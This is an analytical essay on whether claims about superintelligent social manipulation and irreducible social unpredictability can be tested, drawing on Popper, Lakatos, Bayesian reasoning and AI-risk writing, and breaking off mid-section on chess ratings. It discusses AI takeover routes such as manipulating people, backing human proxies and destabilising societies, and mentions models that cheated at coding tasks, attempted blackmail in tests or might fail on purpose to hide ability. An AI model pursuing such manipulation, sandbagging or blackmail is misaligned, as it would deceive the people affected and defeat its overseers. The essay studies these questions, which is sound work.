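# Can Claims About Superhuman Social Manipulation Be Tested?

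## The two claims and the dispute between them

Superhuman social manipulation is the supposed ability of a future artificial intelligence to steer people, institutions and whole societies to outcomes it chooses, by means that no human politician, salesman or con artist could match. The idea fills a gap in the argument that advanced AI could take power from humanity. Until an AI has machines to build factories or carry weapons, it needs people to do those things, and anyone making the argument has to explain why they would. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* counts extreme persuasion among the few routes by which an AI without a body could begin to do harm in the physical world.

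The best-known statement of the wider danger is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect AIs built with anything like present methods to end up with aims alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the critics of this outlook. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal technology", in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. The two camps disagree about much besides manipulation, including how fast AI will spread and whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI never to do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and a takeover by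 manipulation would seem to need both skills.

### The claims in their strong form

The manipulation claim, at full strength, is that a superintelligence could manipulate anything: any person, any institution, any society, into any outcome.

One argument that an AI could control a person, which *levels of superpersuasion* sets out without accepting, starts from the brain. For every action a body can perform, there must be some brain state that would produce it. The AI would have to work out which state produces the action it wants, then bring that state about using only text or sound. It is an open question whether either step is possible. A broader version of the argument starts from physics. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything and the forces acting on it, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". *The Power of Intelligence* points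 out that if the world were that regular, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit the regularity and excel at anything, including managing human beings. The paper then questions whether the world is that regular.

The unpredictability claim runs the other way. Society is irreducibly unpredictable, so nobody, however intelligent, could steer it.

Everyone agrees that people forecast elections and wars badly. The claim is that some of the error is irreducible, meaning that it would remain however good the data and however clever the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor use "irreducible error" for the part that comes from randomness in the events themselves, and they think human performance in forecasting and persuasion is already close to the limit this error sets.

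Careful writers on both sides mostly defend something weaker. *levels of superpersuasion* describes five main levels, from an AI less convincing than a reasonably good salesman to "arbitrary behavioural control", where the machine emits a noise and the listener picks up an axe. Its author would be surprised by anything beyond an AI that is about as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and tailors its pitch to each of very many people at once. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* sets a similar limit. According to the essay, an AI might convince an official that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them, but that does not mean it could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and it probably would not need to.

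The critics' position also has a weaker version. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained humans, preferably working in teams and using simple software. They do not claim that steering is impossible.

The difference between the strong and weak claims matters because people often argue against one and think they have answered the other. *levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He may well be right, but an AI could fail his test every time and still be far more persuasive than any human who has ever lived.

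### What the terms mean

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The chess program on an ordinary phone can beat a grandmaster, but it can only play chess. A superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin at law, physics, and social tasks such as organising a party or sensing when a guest is about to leave.

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. For example, a dentist who gets a patient to book a filling by showing them an X-ray has persuaded them.

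*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The usual example is a car seller who invents another buyer due at three o'clock. Writers in this debate often use the word more loosely, for any decisive influence, which obscures the difference between tricking people and influencing them in other ways. One of the stronger routes to power that *levels of superpersuasion* considers is an AI that runs a company or a government much better than a human could. People would follow its instructions because the instructions were good, which might be alarming but would not involve tricking anyone.

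*Social steering* is bringing about a chosen outcome in a group, market, institution or state. Suppose a parent wants a pedestrian crossing outside a school. She finds out which committee holds the money, learns that its chair faces a close election in May, and hands in her petition in April. The crossing gets built, although she has hardly changed anyone's opinion about road safety. Her neighbour persuades everyone on the street to support a speed limit, but none is introduced because the residents have no power to set one. Persuasion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for steering, and an experiment that measures how far a chatbot shifts opinions does not by itself measure whether the chatbot could steer a government.

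The word "steering" comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, divides the work of intelligence into two kinds. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe. Because predictions can be checked against what happens, two excellent predictors with the same information will tend to agree. Steering is getting the world into some preferred state. Two people who excel at it may prefer entirely different states, as equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do, because skill at steering doesn't determine which state someone prefers.

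Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that prediction and steering are separate in a real mind. They argue that predicting the physical world well takes experiments, and experiments take planning, which is steering. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, accepts the point about experiments but still distinguishes prediction from steering. It argues that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate than one that could not, but still would not control the weather. The reviewer seems right at least that prediction can improve a good deal without any gain in control.

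### Engineered luck

The two claims collide in arguments about how an AI might take over, and the collision is mostly about luck.

Past seizures of power are one source of precedents. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) discusses the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men or fewer set out against empires of millions. He takes them as evidence that a small force with a modest edge in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large region quickly. On this account, an AI would have to be about as cunning relative to its opponents as the conquistadors were relative to theirs, but it would not have to be able to persuade any person of any claim.

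But the conquistadors were also helped by epidemics, resentful local allies and, in Peru, a civil war. When readers pressed him on disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew it after reading several histories of the period. Whether he was right to do so is a question for historians. If the caveat does belong there, a would-be conqueror needs chaos, and it matters a great deal whether chaos can be created or only waited for.

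The alternative, which can be called *engineered luck*, is that the AI brings about the favourable conditions itself. The clearest case for it is in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that grew out of an argument between friends. The sceptical friend held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that rivals are already competing for every easy route to the top, so few remain open. The friend also argued that people adapt. A computer can be compromised suddenly, but people in a society notice that something odd is going on and push back.

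*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites the dictators of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as evidence that a person can take over a state, and argues that an AI could pick a human proxy and help that person do the same. One objection is that Lenin and Bonaparte happened to live in times that magnified their influence, and that nobody can reliably steer into such a position. The essay replies that a stable society can be pushed into instability, and that much of Leninism is advice on how to do this. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and an AI could also fail for years before succeeding. It could back many ambitious people and give more support to whichever of them made progress. The essay's last reply is that "the smarter you are the less 'luck' is needed."

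These replies require quite different things of the AI. Waiting for a war takes patience and the ability to recognise an opening. Backing fifty proxies takes resources, and it works even if the AI can't tell which of them will succeed. Neither is engineered luck in the full sense, because the AI would still need some events to go its way. Pushing a society into crisis is engineered luck, but someone who can start a crisis cannot necessarily choose who wins, and a society in turmoil may be harder to steer than a calm one. A defender of the unpredictability claim would make this objection. A defender of the manipulation claim would answer that a superintelligence could handle the aftermath too, and at that point the two sides tend to stop producing evidence.

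### Why the claims are not opposites

Weakening one claim does not strengthen the other, because the dispute is not a choice between them.

The manipulation claim covers every target and every outcome, so it is false if even one person could not be manipulated into doing one particular thing. If Caplan is right about himself, then the manipulation claim at full strength is false, but that would not tell us whether elections are predictable.

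The unpredictability claim is that society is irreducibly unpredictable, so nobody could steer it. This combines a statement about what an observer can foresee with one about what an agent can bring about. Only the statement about steering contradicts the manipulation claim, but bad forecasting records support the statement about foresight. Concluding that nobody could steer society because it is unpredictable requires a separate argument.

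Chess gives a reason to be wary of that step. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a game against the chess engine Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish, but can predict with great confidence that Stockfish will win. That prediction depends on knowing what the engine is trying to do. Without that knowledge, the outcome would be hard to predict too, even though the engine would control the board just as well.

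It is unclear how far this carries over to societies, since chess has fixed rules and a board in full view, and politics has neither. *levels of superpersuasion* uses the same game to make a different point, that skill does not always make up for a lack of means. A far superhuman engine allowed only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player.

Still, the example is enough to show that the ideas are distinct. The observer's half of the unpredictability claim and the manipulation claim could also both be true or both be false. Both would be true if no one, including the AI, could forecast next year's events, but the AI still reached its goal by adjusting after each surprise. Both would be false if society were like the tides, which people can predict months ahead but cannot change. An AI in such a society could predict every election correctly and have no way to change the result.

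An AI that forecast better than every human would therefore count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view without showing that it could persuade any voter. If people resisted a very persuasive AI, we would still learn little about whether their society is predictable.

### The charge against each side

Critics complain that the manipulation claim is unfalsifiable (no possible observation would count against it), because whenever an AI fails to manipulate someone, a believer can reply that a smarter one would have succeeded. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, but about their book's theory of what AIs will want, not its view of what AIs could talk people into. The unpredictability claim is open to the same complaint, because its defenders can attribute any successful forecast to the easy part of the problem and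 any successful steering to luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly address the difficulty by acknowledging that their predictions need to be more precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience or poorly calibrated confidence.

Three bodies of evidence bear on the dispute, but each addresses only part of it. Persuasion experiments measure what a conversation does to one person's beliefs or behaviour, usually when little is at stake for that person. Forecasting tests measure foresight and are now the most closely watched of the three. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged the best AI and human forecasters too close to tell apart, and proposed using the AI forecasters' future progress to test Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI forecasters level off near the top human standard, there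 may be something special about that standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion as well. If AI forecasters keep improving, the prediction about persuasion looks less likely too. A companion post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, predicts that one of these patterns will emerge within a year or two.

Historical cases are the only evidence of somebody steering a whole society. But they involve human agents and cannot be rerun, and few books are written about the people who tried the same thing and failed.

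## What it means to call a claim unfalsifiable

Critics who call a claim unfalsifiable do not always mean the same thing. Four different complaints go by that name:

- No observation could ever conflict with the claim. "Every substance dissolves in something" is an example, because a substance that has resisted a thousand liquids might dissolve in the next one.
- Nobody can run the test yet. Anyone who guessed in 1900 what the far side of the Moon looked like had to wait until 1959, when a Soviet probe photographed it.
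- The claim is too vague to rule anything out. A horoscope that promises "a challenging month" fits every month.
- Its defenders revise it after each failure, like a preacher who announces a new date for the end of the world whenever the old one passes.

Showing that a claim has one of these problems does not show that it has the others, and each problem needs a different remedy. Waiting may make the Moon guess testable, but it won't help with the horoscope.

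### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, was concerned mainly with claims that no observation could contradict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck as a young man by the contrast between Einstein's theory and psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory implied that heavy bodies deflect light, which sounded unlikely, and the theory would have been refuted if Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 had not shown this. But Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have contradicted Freud's or Adler's theories.

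"All ravens are black" is equivalent to "there is no raven that is not black", so a single white raven would refute it, though no number of black ones would prove it. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, so a working one would refute it.

Popper objected to Marxism for a different reason. He thought it had begun as a scientific theory with real predictions, but that when these failed, its followers added assumptions to make the theory fit the facts. To prevent this, he argued, "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

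Falsifiability is also separate from truth. Popper wrote that he had not been asking when a theory is true, and that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth". If the manipulation claim is unfalsifiable, it isn't a scientific theory in his sense, but a superintelligence might still be able to manipulate everyone. Likewise, society might be impossible to steer even if nobody could test whether it is.

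### What to blame when a prediction fails

In practice, one awkward observation rarely settles anything, and Popper knew this. Someone who reports a white raven may have seen a dove.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty. Scientists almost never draw a prediction from a single claim. They combine the claim with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else:

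> claim + assumption 1 + assumption 2 + … → prediction

If the prediction fails, at least one item on the left is false. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, quotes Duhem on what the experiment leaves open: "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and held that we can test our statements about the world against experience only as a group.

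Suppose an AI has a day to talk a bank manager into opening the vault and fails. The claim that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone yields no prediction about this manager unless we also assume that the AI was a superintelligence, that it was really trying, that a day was long enough and that nobody was coaching the manager. A believer can explain the failure by rejecting any of these assumptions. Similarly, if a forecaster calls forty elections correctly a year ahead, someone who thinks society is irreducibly unpredictable can reply that the elections were lopsided, or that with thousands of people forecasting, one was bound to get lucky. All of these excuses are reasonable, and sometimes one of them will be correct.

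Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, considered how to tell good excuses for a failed prediction from bad ones. He imagined an astronomer who finds a planet straying from the path Newton's laws predict. The astronomer keeps the laws and proposes that an unseen planet is pulling the first off course. When telescopes don't show the unseen planet, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite detects no dust, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. He could continue indefinitely without putting Newton's laws at risk.

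Real astronomers have reasoned this way with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. Astronomers also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

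Lakatos concluded that one should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a core that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. A programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate facts already known. He thought people could keep working on a degenerating programme for a time, since it might recover, but he expected them to be honest about its record.

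His distinction applies to both claims. If a chatbot fails to sway some voters, a defender of the manipulation claim might say that it knew too little about them. This implies that a chatbot with a file on each voter would do better, which researchers can test. The defender might instead say that the chatbot was not intelligent enough, but that implies something new only if researchers can measure its intelligence by something other than its success at manipulating people. Likewise, a defender of the unpredictability claim might say that a successful forecaster got easy questions. That reply makes a new prediction only if the defender can tell the easy questions from the hard ones before anyone knows the answers.

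### The logical form of the two claims

Some of the trouble comes from the form of the claims themselves, and would remain even if everyone involved were perfectly honest. It shows up when the claims are written with their quantifiers, the logician's name for words like "every" and "some". The manipulation claim becomes:

> For every target and every outcome, there is some feasible strategy that would bring about that outcome in that target.

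In symbols, with *t* for the target, *o* for the outcome and *s* for a strategy that a superintelligence could find and carry out:

> ∀t ∀o ∃s: s brings about o in t

The claim is that for each target there is some strategy that works, and the strategy can differ between targets. The claim that one strategy works on everyone is much bolder, and a critic who shows that no single phrase could work on everyone has refuted only that bolder claim.

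Watkins, a follower of Popper, called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements. His examples include "Every substance has a solvent" and "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". Someone who searches for years without finding a soul-mate has not refuted the second, because the soul-mate may live in a town they never visited. A happy couple does not prove it either, because the statement is about everybody.

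He placed such statements in a series of four. The examples in this table apply his scheme to the present dispute:

| Form | Example | Could observation refute it? | Could observation prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular thing happens in a stated place and time | This chatbot will change this juror's vote within an hour | Yes | Yes |
| Everything of a kind is so | No message will ever change this juror's vote | Yes | No |
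| Something of a kind exists | Some message would change this juror's vote | No | Yes |
| For everything there is something | For every juror, some message would change that juror's vote | No | No |

The manipulation claim is hard to refute more because of the word "some" than the word "every". If a defender weakened it to "for nine people in ten, some strategy would work", a failed attempt would still refute nothing, because an untried strategy might have succeeded. Limiting the strategies would make the claim testable.

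Watkins explains why with the example of a mermaid. If there is a mermaid in a region that someone can search completely, the searcher is certain to see her. If they can search only a random tenth of the region, the chance is one in ten. The larger the region, the less a failed search counts against her existence, and if the region has no boundary, the searcher has no reason to expect to see her even if she exists. Similarly, he says, failed medical research can never refute the claim that a cure exists, but it can refute the claim that three years of hard research would find one.

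A falsifiable claim about manipulation would be something like "this model, with a week and a text channel, will get at least half of these volunteers to give away their prize money". It is much narrower than the claim that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone into anything, and a defender may fairly object that its failure would not refute the broader claim.

Mongin (1986) points out in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* that Watkins's result assumes that the things under discussion are infinite in number. There are finitely many people, and finitely many messages of any given length, so in principle one could try them all. But an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10^20,000 different messages of 10,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. An experimenter also can't erase a person's memory of one message before trying the next.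 The claim is therefore untestable in practice, even though the numbers of people and messages are finite.

The manipulation claim can be unfalsifiable and still meaningful. Watkins points out that "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, even though it fits every observation of gold failing to dissolve. Similarly, the manipulation claim contradicts the hypothesis that no message could make a certain judge take a bribe. That hypothesis is falsifiable, since one successful bribe would refute it. So a sceptic who names a person and a deed, as Caplan does with his ten words, takes a risk of being refuted that the believer does not.

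The sceptic's own theory about society is less straightforward. The part about prediction becomes:

> There is some level of error below which no feasible predictor can go.

In symbols, with *p* for a predictor and ε for the error floor:

> ∃ε > 0 ∀p: the long-run error of p is at least ε

If someone states the floor, the claim is as falsifiable as the one about ravens. Suppose a political scientist says that nobody will ever be able to call more than 90% of close elections correctly a year ahead, and then a forecaster calls 97 out of 100 correctly. This does not strictly contradict the claim, because a forecaster whose true accuracy was 90% would do at least that well by luck about 0.8% of the time. But people who work with statistics set a threshold in advance, and most would regard the claim as refuted, or test the forecaster on another hundred elections if they were still in doubt.

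If nobody states the error floor, no result can refute the claim that one exists. The political scientist can raise the limit on accuracy to 98%, and then to 99.5%. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a floor too low to have shown up yet. People usually say "society is irreducibly unpredictable" without giving a number, which makes it no more testable than the claim it is meant to answer.

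### The case against Yudkowsky and Soares

Barnett and colleagues, the co-founders of the company Mechanize, want the theory of alien motives in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to have some support from systems that already exist. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence before taking the theory seriously, but they argue that if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems, then it is functionally unfalsifiable".

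Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some existing AI systems already behave as a theory of alien drives would predict. Their examples include a model that cheated at coding tasks, another that attempted blackmail in a test, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating, blackmail and admiration for Hitler are all thoroughly human. They also object to the book's argument that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives because its makers trained it to sound friendly. They point out that one could say the same about a colleague who brings in home-made cookies. The colleague might be generous or might be plotting to poison the office, but without specific evidence of a plot, nobody takes the second possibility seriously.

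The essay makes two objections that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the theory predicts nothing about present AIs. The second is that it predicts the wrong thing, since on its most natural reading we should be catching AIs plotting against us. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues thought this rarely happened. But if a theory is compatible with every observation, no observation can count against it. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about how people handle the theory over time, much like Popper's complaint about Marxism. Barnett and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or whether the claims were always vague enough to fit anything, and they think the result is the same either way. The difference does matter to anyone who wants to repair the theory, because clearer wording would fix vagueness, while constant reinterpretation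 calls for a record of the theory's claims written beforehand.

Some readers of Barnett and colleagues objected that a logical argument is also a kind of evidence, and that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. This seems right, within limits. An argument can show without any experiment that a danger is worth taking seriously, but it is harder to see how argument alone could justify near-certainty about something as complicated as an AI's motives. Critics become suspicious when such confidence comes with few checkable predictions.

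Another possible reply is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. That is true, but physicists are confident about the atom because they have watched huge numbers of similar atoms decay. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also predict where it will appear in the sky next week, which lets others check the prediction before the impact. If a theory predicts only the outcome, we need some other reason to trust it.

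The manipulation claim is in one respect easier to test, because persuasive ability is easier to observe than motives. A friendly AI and an AI that is pretending to be friendly may behave identically, so behaviour is weak evidence about motives. To test persuasion, we can check whether the juror changes her vote. An AI could hide its ability by failing on purpose, but a defender who gives this explanation adds an assumption about motives, so the essay's original charge applies again.

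In another respect, the charge applies fully. "A superintelligence could manipulate anyone" implies nothing about present chatbots without an assumption about how persuasive power grows with intelligence. If that power grows steadily, today's systems should show a trend. If it appears suddenly at some unknown level of ability, no test of a weaker system can count against the claim, which is then functionally unfalsifiable in the sense Barnett and colleagues describe. Their standard also applies to critics of the manipulation claim, who need to say what should be difficult for present systems, and how difficult.

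### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

A related argument arose in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced in its communications strategy that it was putting policy and communications ahead of technical research (MIRI, 2024). One reader complained that the institute's researchers rarely predicted anything new about the period before the catastrophe they expected, which made their theories look unfalsifiable.

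One reply was that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. On this view, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival. If the forecast of doom and the forecast of safety agree about everything until the last moment, neither can be tested before then, and the lack of a test can't count against only one of them. We can still ask whether the people on each side are looking for predictions on which they differ, or avoiding them as fortune-tellers do.

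The opposing view was that some pairs of rival theories are plainly asymmetric, such as "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again." If he came tomorrow, that would refute the second, but nothing that happens tomorrow could refute the first. The reply was that a day without a Second Coming is still very slightly more likely if there will never be one, so each such day is a tiny piece of evidence against the first theory.

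Two anglers disagree about whether there is a pike in a lake that nobody can drain. Catching a pike would settle the matter, but catching nothing all day would contradict neither theory. By Popper's standard, then, only "there is no pike" is falsifiable, and the defender of asymmetry is right. But the defender of symmetry is right too, because each day without a bite is some evidence against the pike and for its absence. After a month of such days, the angler who believes in the pike should be less confident than at the start.

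People in this argument use "unfalsifiable" both for theories that no observation can logically contradict and for theories that observations cannot distinguish from a rival. The defender of asymmetry suggested calling theories that make the same predictions "indistinguishable", which would have avoided most of the argument.

The symmetric view, however, overlooks how easily each theory could have been wrong. Suppose that the sky is green according to one theory and could be any colour according to another. Their predictions differ, so observation can distinguish them, but the sky's colour could refute only the first. If the sky turns out to be green, that supports the first theory more strongly, because it could so easily have been wrong.

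Philosophers had a version of this dispute in the 1950s. Watkins, who was thinking about refutation, held that one could confirm "Every substance has a solvent" but never disconfirm it. Hempel was thinking about support. In *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* (1958), he replied that on his own theory of evidence, if observations can confirm a statement, they can also disconfirm it, because evidence for its negation is evidence against it.

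### How a claim can lose support without being refuted

Probability theory provides a way to measure support. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule says how far the observation should change the odds between them. With *H₁* and *H₂* for the hypotheses and *E* for the observation:

> P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

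Here *P(H₁ | E)* means the probability of *H₁* given that *E* has happened. In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the anglers think it equally likely that there is or isn't a pike, and agree that if there is one, they have a 10% chance of catching it on any given day. A day without a catch has a probability of 0.9 if the pike exists and 1 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. One such day barely changes the probability that the pike exists. After thirty, the ratio is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, and that probability has fallen from 50% to roughly 4%, even though the anglers have never observed anything that contradicts the pike's existence.

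If the lake were an ocean, where the daily chance of catching this one fish is one in a million, thirty days without a catch would give a likelihood ratio of 0.99997, and the odds would barely move. A claim about an unlimited region, like Watkins's mermaid, is immune to evidence for the same reason, since every failed search has a likelihood ratio very close to 1. A manipulation claim also becomes immune if its defender will not say how often an AI of a given ability should succeed, because nobody can then tell how much a failed attempt should lower the odds.

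Bayes' rule also implies that anyone who would treat a startling feat of machine persuasion as evidence for the manipulation claim must treat its absence as evidence against the claim. If the feat is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, its absence must be less probable when the claim is true, because the probabilities of the feat and its absence add up to 1. The two effects can be very unequal. To take invented numbers, say the feat has a 20% chance of occurring in a trial if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 20, while not seeing it would multiply them by 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81. A defender can therefore reasonably discount one failure, but discounting twenty independent failures would mean ignoring a likelihood ratio of about 0.014.

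The same rule applies to the unpredictability claim, even when nobody has stated a floor. A long run of increasingly accurate forecasts would be more likely if there were no floor, or only a very low one, than if the floor were close to present human performance. Such a run could never refute the claim that some floor exists, but it would make lower floors more likely, and a lower floor gives less support to the argument that nobody could steer society.

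Auxiliary assumptions also matter here, because they determine the probability each view gives to a result. Suppose a chatbot proves exactly as good at raising money for charity as the best human fundraisers. Someone who believes that persuasion has a ceiling near the human level might have given this result a probability of 60%. Someone who believes there is no such ceiling might have given it 20%, because an AI could as easily have been much worse or much better than people. The tie would then favour the ceiling by three to one. But if the second person had already expected AI to be reaching the human level around now, on its way past it, they might also have given the result 60%, and it would favour neither side. These probabilities are useful only if both people write them down before the trial, because afterwards each will be tempted to remember having expected the result.

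## The claim that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone

Yudkowsky's main case for the manipulation claim starts from computer security. He set it out in a dialogue drafted in 2024 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, left out of the book, and later published separately. Two quiz-show contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, are asked whether a superintelligence could perform various feats. Soberskeptic keeps saying no, and the host keeps pointing out that somebody has already performed the feat in question. The last question is what a superintelligence could cause to happen in a person's mind by talking to them.

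The argument has four steps:

1. Clever people have often done things that looked impossible, so failing to see how something could be done is poor evidence that it can't be.
2. A human mind has nothing resembling software security.
3. A superintelligence would search for ways to influence a mind far better than we can, and would find some that we can't foresee.
4. A person's confidence that they could refuse is therefore no protection.

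### Surprises in computer security

The first question is whether a superintelligence could read the secret key a device uses to sign messages by pointing a video camera at the device's power light. Soberskeptic thinks the idea is absurd, but security researchers have done something harder. A device draws slightly different amounts of power during an encryption calculation depending on the key, and this can make a light on the same circuit flicker. A video camera records each frame row by row, so it can sample the light far more than sixty times a second. The researchers filmed the light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with a Samsung phone, and recovered the phone's 378-bit key.

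Another question is about a program that provably never writes to a certain part of memory. Soberskeptic reasonably says that not even a superintelligence can violate a valid proof. The proof, however, assumes that the memory chips behave normally. An attack called Rowhammer accesses some memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighboring cells. This can change the forbidden memory even though the mathematics is correct.

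These cases show that being unable to see how something could be done is weak evidence that nobody could do it. If people usually fail to foresee tricks that exist, then failing to foresee one is almost as likely when it exists as when it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This removes one reason for doubting that a feat is possible, but someone who thought it unlikely on other grounds can still think so.

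The quiz also has a selection problem, because its host knew the answers when choosing the questions. Soberskeptic would win every round if another host asked about perpetual motion machines or the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key if it is used correctly.

Even the successful attacks depended on certain conditions. The camera attack works only if the device keeps using its key for about an hour. In another demonstration, researchers made the memory of a computer with no network connection transmit radio signals, but they needed a hacked phone nearby to receive them. Oldhand gives a superintelligence only a 10% chance of reading the key from a randomly selected device. An AI that could control one person in ten would be alarming, but it would not meet the claim that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone.

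### From software to minds

Oldhand describes a secure mind. It would never accept an argument whose conclusion didn't follow from its premises. Nothing anyone said could lead it to harm itself or endanger others. Its mistakes would be random and individual, so that no bad idea could spread from one person to the next. No human meets these conditions, as the success of pyramid schemes shows.

A person who is easy to fool can still be hard to control. A two-year-old accepts terrible arguments, yet her parents cannot reliably get her to eat broccoli.

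Surprises in computer security may also be weak evidence about minds. An attacker can buy the same model of phone as the victim, practise on it for months and restart it after every failure. The attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and a method that works on one copy of a program will often work on millions. People differ from one another, and a manipulator cannot restart a person after a failed attempt, because the person remembers it and may warn friends. Engineers also know in detail how a memory chip works, whereas nobody understands a particular voter's mind that well.

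Part of the analogy still holds despite these objections. Many security failures happen because the defender is thinking about the program while the attacker is working on the electronics, and a brain has lower levels too. In 1997 a flashing scene in a Pokémon cartoon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital, some of them with seizures. So some inputs do bypass judgement and willpower, but causing a seizure is far cruder than getting a particular viewer to take a chosen action.

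An AI might also regain the attacker's chance to practise by building a model of its target and rehearsing on it. How much this would help depends on the model's accuracy, which researchers can measure by comparing its predictions of a person's behaviour with what the person does.

### What a better search can find

The third step depends on how far above us a superintelligence would be. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein looks large only because we deal only with human minds. That distance is tiny compared with the range of possible brain designs, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. A mind far beyond the human range would consider possibilities that would never occur to us.

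However, a better search can find only what exists. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent because the game has nothing more to discover. Davidmanheim (2025) argues in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that we can mostly follow what a superhuman chess program is doing, even when its style is alien, because it is still playing chess. Superintelligence might be bounded like this in general, or it might extend to behaviour we could never understand. The answer seems to depend on the domain, and nobody knows which kind of domain human conversation is.

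Finding a good plan also doesn't guarantee getting one's way. One participant in an exchange in The Argument, an online magazine, said that the importance of intelligence becomes obvious only when the gap is large. By this account, someone with an IQ of 130 may plan no better than someone with 120, but almost certainly plans better than someone with 80. Another replied that many academics are much smarter than the people who run the country, and that their intelligence gets them almost nothing. Both may be right. The academics show that money, position and allies easily outweigh a small advantage in intelligence, and we have no examples of a very large advantage among adults competing for power.

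In the fourth step, Soberskeptic says that humans are ornery and can decline to believe whatever a superintelligence tells them. Oldhand answers that this attitude might suit the AI very well, since people who are certain that words can't sway them will see no danger in listening to it for hours.

This is a fair warning about overconfidence, but as an argument it would let any response count as a success for the AI. If people agree with the AI, it has persuaded them, and if they refuse, it has led them to refuse. Popper made the same objection to psychoanalysis.

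Oldhand's claim also becomes weaker as the conversation goes on. By the end, Oldhand is asking whether a superintelligence could fail to get "anything useful" out of a human brain. Getting something useful out of everyone is much easier than getting everyone to do whatever one chooses. A shopkeeper, for example, gets something useful from most customers without controlling any of them.

Someone who doubts their own resistance can take precautions, such as refusing to talk to the AI or arranging beforehand that a colleague must approve any decision. The dialogue gives good reasons not to rely on feeling immune, but they are not reasons to think that every precaution would fail.

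### Losing to a stronger chess player

Someone can defend this claim without knowing what words a superintelligence would use. Similarly, we can expect to lose a chess game to Stockfish, a much stronger player, without predicting any of its moves.

That expectation rests on results. Chess organisations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, then:

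> expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

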